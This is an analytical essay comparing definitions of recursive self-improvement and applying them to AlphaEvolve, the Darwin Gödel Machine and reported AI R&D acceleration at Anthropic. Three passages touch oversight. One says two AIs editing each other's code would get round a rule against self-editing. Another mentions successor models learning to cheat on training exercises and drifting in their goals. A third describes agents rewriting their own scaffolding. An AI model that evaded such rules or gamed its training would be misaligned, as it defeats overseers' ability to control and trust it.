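In the equations, the numbers of lathes and drills grow at a constant percentage rate for ever because everything that might run short is left out. Jain and Krishna similarly assume that the raw materials for each reaction are plentiful and fixed in concentration. If the factory runs out of steel, growth stops, even though every arrow in the diagram is still there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists things that could limit a loop in AI research, including energy, data, the number of experiments a laboratory can run and the time people take to make decisions. It concludes that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

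The equations also assume that each link keeps the same strength. Growth can be faster than any exponential if two improvements multiply each other's effects, as in the example of software and hardware, or much slower than exponential if the best improvements come first. Hanson thought Yudkowsky had chosen his mathematics too selectively, since anyone can derive growth to infinity by picking two factors that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns and all the other factors. Real economies, he wrote, usually have dozens of factors and several loops, which normally add up to plain exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. He accepted that a loop might grow as Yudkowsky described if it were much stronger than everything that damped it.

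A diagram can also show a loop that exists only in its labels. "Better AI leads to more productive research, which leads to better AI" has "better AI" at both ends, but the phrase may mean something different each time. If the first AI is better at designing experiments and the research produces one that is better only at writing emails, the second AI does not make research any more productive, so there is no loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the similar point that an AI that improves at general tasks may be no better at the research tasks that hold up progress.

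*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deals with a harder case of merging. It separates an AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, how much research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. The paper argues that a model combining the two leads to the implausible conclusion that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

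Suppose a project has ten tasks that take people a month each, one after another, and an AI can do nine of them. However efficient the AI becomes at those nine, the project still takes at least a month, so it can never go more than ten times as fast. Learning the tenth task would remove that limit. A model with a single variable for "AI quality" would treat becoming more efficient and learning new tasks as interchangeable, and could predict explosive growth from a loop that would actually stall.

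### Two programs that rewrite each other

Even with the right variables, calling a process "self-improvement" requires deciding what counts as the self. Phil Goetz, who had pressed Yudkowsky on negative feedback, took up this question in a separate post by comparing self-improving AI with recursive functions in programming. A function is recursive if it calls itself. Goetz wrote two functions that do nothing but call each other. Neither calls itself, but they keep calling each other until the computer runs out of space to keep track of the calls.

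Goetz then imagined two AIs in the same position. Neither can modify itself or wants to, but each can modify the other. The first wants to use the second for some task, so it improves the second's code. The second improves the first's code because it wants to use the first for a different task. Goetz thought people could easily miss this possibility if they pictured only a program that rewrites its own source code.

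Two AIs that modify each other can form the same kind of loop as the lathes and drills in the factory. If each AI's changes make the other a better programmer, the first AI improves the second, which can then make better improvements to the first. The pair is recursively self-improving, even though neither AI is on its own. If the second AI only makes the first better at translating French, there is no such loop, because the first gets no better at improving the second. The two AIs need not share a goal or know that they are part of a pair. A rule that no AI may edit its own code would not stop them, because each edits only the other's.

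A program that does edit itself may look much the same up close. One of Goetz's readers pointed out that a program cannot safely rewrite the instructions it is carrying out, so it has to edit a copy and then start the copy, or edit some part that is not running. Another reader thought that only a few functions would need such care. Either way, one part does the editing and another part changes, so whether the program has modified "itself" depends on how closely one looks. The level of detail does not affect whether there is a return path, because the edited part either helps with the next edit or does not.

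The line between an optimiser and its knowledge can also depend on how the system is described. Goetz described four logic programs and asked whether they were different enough to count as separate cases. The first can rewrite its facts, the second can also add rules, the third can also delete rules, and the fourth can also rewrite its logic. A new rule might count as knowledge or as a change in how the program reasons.

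A reader suggested a measurement that avoids having to choose. Take any program that could run on the AI's hardware, and compare how long it takes to run directly with how long the AI would take to imitate it. An AI that can write and run machine code would be no slower. One that can use only a higher-level language might be 10 to 100 times slower, and one that has to work through each step on paper tape would be billions of times slower. People with pencil and paper are close to the last case. They could carry out a better algorithm for storing memories by hand, but far too slowly to think with it.

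This gives Hanson a reason to treat minds differently from other things people have learned to change, and it also shows what Tyler got right. A person with a computer can run almost any procedure at full speed if they can write it as a program, but the computer does not help with things they do in their heads without knowing how they do them.

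## Four rival criteria for recursive self-improvement

In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave two different answers to whether recursive self-improvement had begun, because he used two definitions of the term, not because he had changed his mind about any fact. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which he wrote with Marina Favaro, reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and concludes that "we are not there yet". In *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) called this the "maximalist" version and described a more "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to speed up and the gains compound. He thought Anthropic's figures suggested that the prosaic version had started there.

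People now use at least four criteria:

1. Any feedback: AI helps people make better AI.
2. Self-sustaining feedback: AI helps so much that progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or more chips.
3. Full autonomy: an AI builds a better successor without people.
4. Self-rewriting: an AI changes the algorithm it runs on.

Cunningham's survey of definitions suggests that "recursive self-improvement" came to cover all of these because later authors adopted the phrase without always keeping its meaning. Most of the terms he collected appear in only one publication each. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "recursive self-improvement" for an early AI that designs an improved version of itself, which does the same in turn. In April 2026 the economist Tom Davidson and his co-authors used it for AI systems that become "increasingly capable" of improving themselves, which allows for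 degrees. Two months later Favaro and Clark required full autonomy.

### Any feedback from AI to AI progress

A note by two METR researchers names several people who count any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement as recursive self-improvement, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk. It also lists the forum LessWrong, which is doubtful because LessWrong's wiki requires a system to improve its own ability to make self-improvements. The wiki classes human progress as non-recursive self-improvement because people still have the brains they were born with.

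The any-feedback criterion covers more than loops back to the optimiser. Suppose a laboratory's AI answers customers' emails, and the laboratory spends the extra revenue on running more copies of the same AI for its researchers. This meets the criterion because AI has contributed to AI progress, but every copy works on problems in the same way as before. The criterion is also met if the laboratory instead uses the AI's ideas to train a model that is better at research, but in that case the loop does change an optimiser.

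It also puts the start of recursive self-improvement several years ago, because Anthropic's staff were already pasting short pieces of chatbot-written code into their work in 2023. Anyone who holds this criterion can say the process has begun without expecting anything unusual to follow.

### Feedback that speeds progress up by itself

The same METR note gives the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as an example of someone who reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the note's two authors and seven other economists chose not to use the phrase as a technical term. They ask instead whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the computing power for training and all other outside inputs stopped growing.

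Their basic model has two feedback routes. Better algorithms may make further improvements easier or harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Suppose a 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4% and also raises AI capability by 0.5%. If each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%, the second route adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4%, for a total of 0.8%. Because the total is below 1%, growth slows in percentage terms. If each 1% of capability raised the rate of discovery by 1.4%, the total would be 1.1% and growth would speed up. The 1% threshold is equivalent to the exponent of one in Yudkowsky's equation.

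The condition about outside inputs matters because progress can be fast without self-sustaining feedback. One laboratory might improve its models by 50% a year because its backers keep buying more chips. Another, whose staff and chips stay fixed, might improve its models by 10% in the first year, 11% in the second and 12.1% in the third. Only the second has self-sustaining feedback, though it would take 17 years to match the first laboratory's pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above one, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. A system can progress rapidly without ever reaching that point, or pass it before anyone sees an acceleration.

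This criterion measures the strength of a loop but not what the loop changes. EURISKO changed its own heuristics, so it was recursive by the definition used here, but it would fail this criterion because its gains died out. Conversely, a growing number of copies that kept finding cheaper ways to run themselves could pass even if they never changed how they search.

Meeting the criterion at one time also doesn't guarantee meeting it later. The economists expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the remaining parts limit further progress.

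### An AI that builds its successor

*When AI builds itself* uses full autonomy as its criterion, and much of the press has adopted it. The LessWrong discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* describes a similar "easy" version, in which AI systems replace human researchers and go on developing better AI.

The criterion concerns whether humans or machines complete the feedback loop. A loop can include human testers, so removing them may speed it up but does not create it. Full autonomy does not make a loop strong either, as the discussion of Cotra's milestones showed. Cunningham and his co-authors cite Good's 1965 argument as an example of treating automation as if it guaranteed an explosion.

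An AI could also build a successor without improving anything. A capable agent with the code, data and instructions that produced it might train a near-copy of itself without help. The near-copy would be no better than the original at designing the next successor.

It is unclear how much human involvement the criterion allows. One participant in the LessWrong discussion called it a continuum, pointed out that Claude Code already writes most of the code that improves Claude Code, and asked how far out of the loop people would need to be. Suppose AIs do all the research at a laboratory, but a manager has to approve the plan for each training run. If she approves every plan, the laboratory would work much the same without her, but if she rejects a third of them for good reasons, she is still doing some of the research.

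*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* avoids part of this difficulty by separating automation from "automatability". AI research is automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, even if regulation or caution keeps people in their jobs. The criterion therefore depends on what AI can do, though nobody can be sure whether AI meets it until someone tries.

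### An AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on

Some writers think all of these uses are too loose. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen objects to calling automated AI research recursive self-improvement. He takes Yudkowsky to have meant by the term an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. For example, an AI might realise that its working memory is too small for research and enlarge it directly. Lermen argues that present AI systems cannot do this because they have no special insight into their own workings. An AI doing AI research would mostly prepare data, adjust settings and design training exercises, much as human researchers do.

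Lermen thinks an AI that understood itself could improve quickly, and might know how its goals were stored and so be able to preserve them. An AI that trained successors it did not understand would get slower feedback, and its successors' goals might drift further with each generation. The process could also fail if new models learned to cheat on training exercises that weaker models had designed. He still expects automated research to greatly speed up AI development.

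Lermen is right about Yudkowsky's favourite example. But Yudkowsky did not require self-understanding. He called EURISKO more recursive than humans even though he thought it changed itself blindly or by simple rules. Lermen's requirement makes more sense as a claim about how strong the loop is. A mind that knows why a change will work wastes fewer attempts, so its loop should be faster and stronger, but a mind that finds improvements by trial and error can have a loop too.

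The "hard" version in the LessWrong discussion is stricter still. It requires an AI to change something about itself other than its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that make up most of a language model. The changed AI must have exactly the same memories and goals but need less data or computing power. The post's example is a model that replaces one of its standard components with a different type of network without losing anything it knows. The post's author calls this completely unrealistic and suspects that it may be impossible with neural networks.

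This definition does not match a loop back to the optimiser very well. A language model's reasoning is mostly in its weights, so an AI that adjusted its own weights and became a much better planner would have changed how it thinks, yet the hard version would exclude it. The hard version would include an AI that reasoned as before but needed fewer chips, although that AI would resemble the compiler that compiles itself, which runs faster but makes the same decisions. Needing less data is different, because an AI that learns more from each example has changed how it learns.

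The author also says that the hard version carries no danger of misalignment, since the AI modifies itself instead of creating a successor. This follows only because the definition assumes that the AI's goals survive the change. An AI could damage its goals by mistake while modifying itself, and the result would then not count as the hard version.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an AI system that improved the training of the models it runs on. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the system keeps the better ones in a pool, from which it draws examples for the next round. AlphaEvolve therefore works only on problems where a computer can score the answer.

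One of these problems was how to divide large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in training a neural network, into pieces that suit Google's chips. AlphaEvolve found a rule that made this part of the software 23% faster on average. Google DeepMind reported that this reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, and that such work had taken engineers months and now took days.

Making the step 23% faster saved 1% of the total training time, so the step takes up only about a twentieth of the total. Even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%. This kind of limit produces a growth spurt, since AlphaEvolve would have to speed up other parts of training to achieve further gains.

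On a rough estimate, the 1% saving could have improved the next Gemini only slightly. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that multiplying training compute by *e*, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If Google spent the saving on more training, the score would rise by about 0.065 points. By their figures, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the gain is about a fifteenth of the difference between those two versions.

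The loop is real because Gemini's work helps train the next Gemini, which can then run AlphaEvolve. But the discovery itself reduces the resources needed for training without changing what the model learns or how it reasons. It changes the optimiser only through whatever Google does with the resources saved. AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and said that each round of feedback took months.

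### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes itself more directly. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so Zhang and her colleagues used tests instead.

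The system is a coding agent, a language model with surrounding code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the machine chooses an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent looks at tasks it failed and edits its own surrounding code. The machine then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works. Keeping weaker versions is useful because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible.

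After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages. The agents used the same language model throughout, but they had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files and had begun to produce several solutions and choose among them.

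Zhang and her colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits, so improvements in coding could not help with later edits. This version gained less than the full system. Nobody made this comparison for EURISKO's fleets. It shows that some of the progress came from the loop, but not that the loop could sustain itself. The system could improve how it used its language model, but not the model itself, and people had fixed the rules for running the archive and choosing which agent to modify next.

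The machine relies on editing an agent being a programming task, so a better programmer is also a better improver. An agent that got better at marking essays would not get better at improving agents in the same way. In 2026 Zhang and a partly different group published a successor, *Hyperagents*, to address this limitation. It puts the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the modifications into one program and lets the system edit both, so the procedure for finding improvements can also improve. The system added a lasting memory and a way of tracking its performance, and some of these changes also helped when the researchers moved it to other kinds of task.

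In Yudkowsky's terms, *Hyperagents* is the clearer case of recursion because its output changes how it makes further changes. It would still fail Lermen's test because the underlying language model does not change.

### A frontier laboratory

A laboratory contains many loops of this kind, and most of them run through people. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, though it measured nearly all of them itself. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1%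 in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work.

The code figures are not enough to show the "compounding speedup" that Clark describes. The gains compound only if the extra code produces better models sooner and those models speed up the next round. But the amount of code would also rise if better models arrived on their old schedule and engineers gave each one more to do.

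Evidence on what Claude can do alone is mixed. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another trial, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. They closed 97% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision, compared with 23% for two researchers who had about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

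Anthropic also tested models' judgement by asking what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's poor record at estimating their own speedup.

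#### Is the feedback self-sustaining?

Cunningham and his co-authors used the fourfold figure in a rough test. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed one. The first is how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, which they set to one because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The second is the 6.5 points of capability that a model gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The third is how much each extra point adds to research effort, for which they had almost no direct evidence. To meet the condition, each point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

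They then estimated how much each point had added to researchers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, each point has added about 9%, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about four. At 15% a point, the increase would have been about ninefold. They concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was probably not yet self-sustaining, although it seemed to be getting stronger.

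The result depends heavily on the inputs. One estimate the economists cite is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort were still tripling each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. But if effort were growing ninefold a year, perhaps because laboratories were running far more AI researchers, the threshold would rise to about 30%. The economists called the calculation tentative, and it supports only tentative conclusions.

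#### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR gathered newer evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

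METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. On these figures, Anthropic was progressing about 1.6 times as fast as it would have without AI.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Cunningham and his co-authors had warned that AI progress might accelerate in the narrow abilities useful for improving algorithms but not in broader ones. Anthropic also redacted most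 of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

Even if the figure of 1.9 were exact, it would not show whether the feedback is self-sustaining. A laboratory that gave its staff a very good assistant might double its pace once and then continue steadily at the new speed. The feedback is self-sustaining if the pace would keep rising with a fixed staff and fixed chips. This is hard to observe at frontier laboratories, where both have been growing quickly.

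The assessment contains weak evidence that the loop is getting stronger. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort also doubled, the step from Mythos 5 to the newer model would reach the economists' 15% threshold, provided the newer model was no more than about five points ahead. But the figures come from informal polls and interviews, and research effort rises by less than staff productivity because experiments also need computing power.

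The finding on autonomy is clearer. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR judged AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role.

### The four criteria applied

The table applies each criterion to the three cases, using Anthropic as the laboratory.

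| Criterion | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | Yes. It cut the training time of the models it runs on by 1%. | Yes. Better coding agents made better edits to their own code. | Yes. Claude writes most of the merged code and helps with research. |
| Self-sustaining feedback | No sign of it. The gain was small and the step it improved has little left to give. | Not shown. The loop helped, but a fixed language model limits it. | Uncertain. The September estimate was 9% a point against a threshold of 15%, and later evidence points to a stronger loop. |
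| Full autonomy | No. People chose the problem, wrote the test and trained the next Gemini. | In part. It builds new agents without help, but not new models. | No. People still set directions and control the main stages of training. |
| Self-rewriting | No. It changed software used in training, not the way Gemini thinks. | In part. It rewrites the code around the model and leaves the model alone. | No. Claude helps to train successors whose inner workings neither it nor its developers fully understand. |

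The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to rewriting itself, but it has had little effect on AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's loop has a far larger effect but depends on hundreds of people. The order of the three cases changes with the criterion, so no single scale from weak to strong recursion can rank them correctly on all four.

### Which disagreements are about words

A disagreement is verbal if both sides expect the same things to happen and differ only in what to call them. Clark's two statements of June 2026 are the simplest example. For another, OpenAI said at about the same time that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, quotes this remark and calls the potential for recursive self-improvement distant, but it uses the term for a system that manages its own improvement indefinitely. OpenAI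 could agree that no such system exists.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has also used the phrase in the looser way. The blogger therandomarchivist's *2027* quotes him as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". He explained that researchers and models were working together on the next models. That meets the any-feedback criterion, but someone who requires full autonomy could accept his explanation and still deny that recursive self-improvement had begun.

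Lermen's complaint is partly about terminology. He and OpenAI can agree that AI will do more and more AI research without understanding itself, and still disagree about whether to call that recursive self-improvement. But he also predicts that an AI able to rewrite its own algorithm would very probably improve quickly, while the outcome of automated research is harder to foresee. Someone who expected automated research to bring equally rapid improvement would disagree with him about what will happen.

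Other disputes would remain even if everyone adopted the same definition. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in June that shortages of data and computing power stand in the way. In November, METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up over the following year. Their expectations differ, although Barnett may have been thinking further ahead. Anthropic's staff and their critics also disagree about whether models will pick up research judgement as they do other skills, or whether present training methods cannot produce it.

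The size of the recent acceleration is also a factual question, which choosing a definition of recursive self-improvement can't settle. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected before METR's report that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, compared with the figure of 1.9.

Some disputes involve both facts and definitions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read its findings alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Whether she is right depends on how fast progress has been and on what the policy's wording requires. The wording matters because a company can attach duties to such a threshold, and a looser or stricter reading changes when those duties apply.

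Researchers most need better data on how much research effort each gain in AI capability adds. Cunningham and his co-authors would like a randomised trial. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much progress each group makes with the same number of people and chips. This would test the laboratory's loop the way Yudkowsky proposed to test Intel's.
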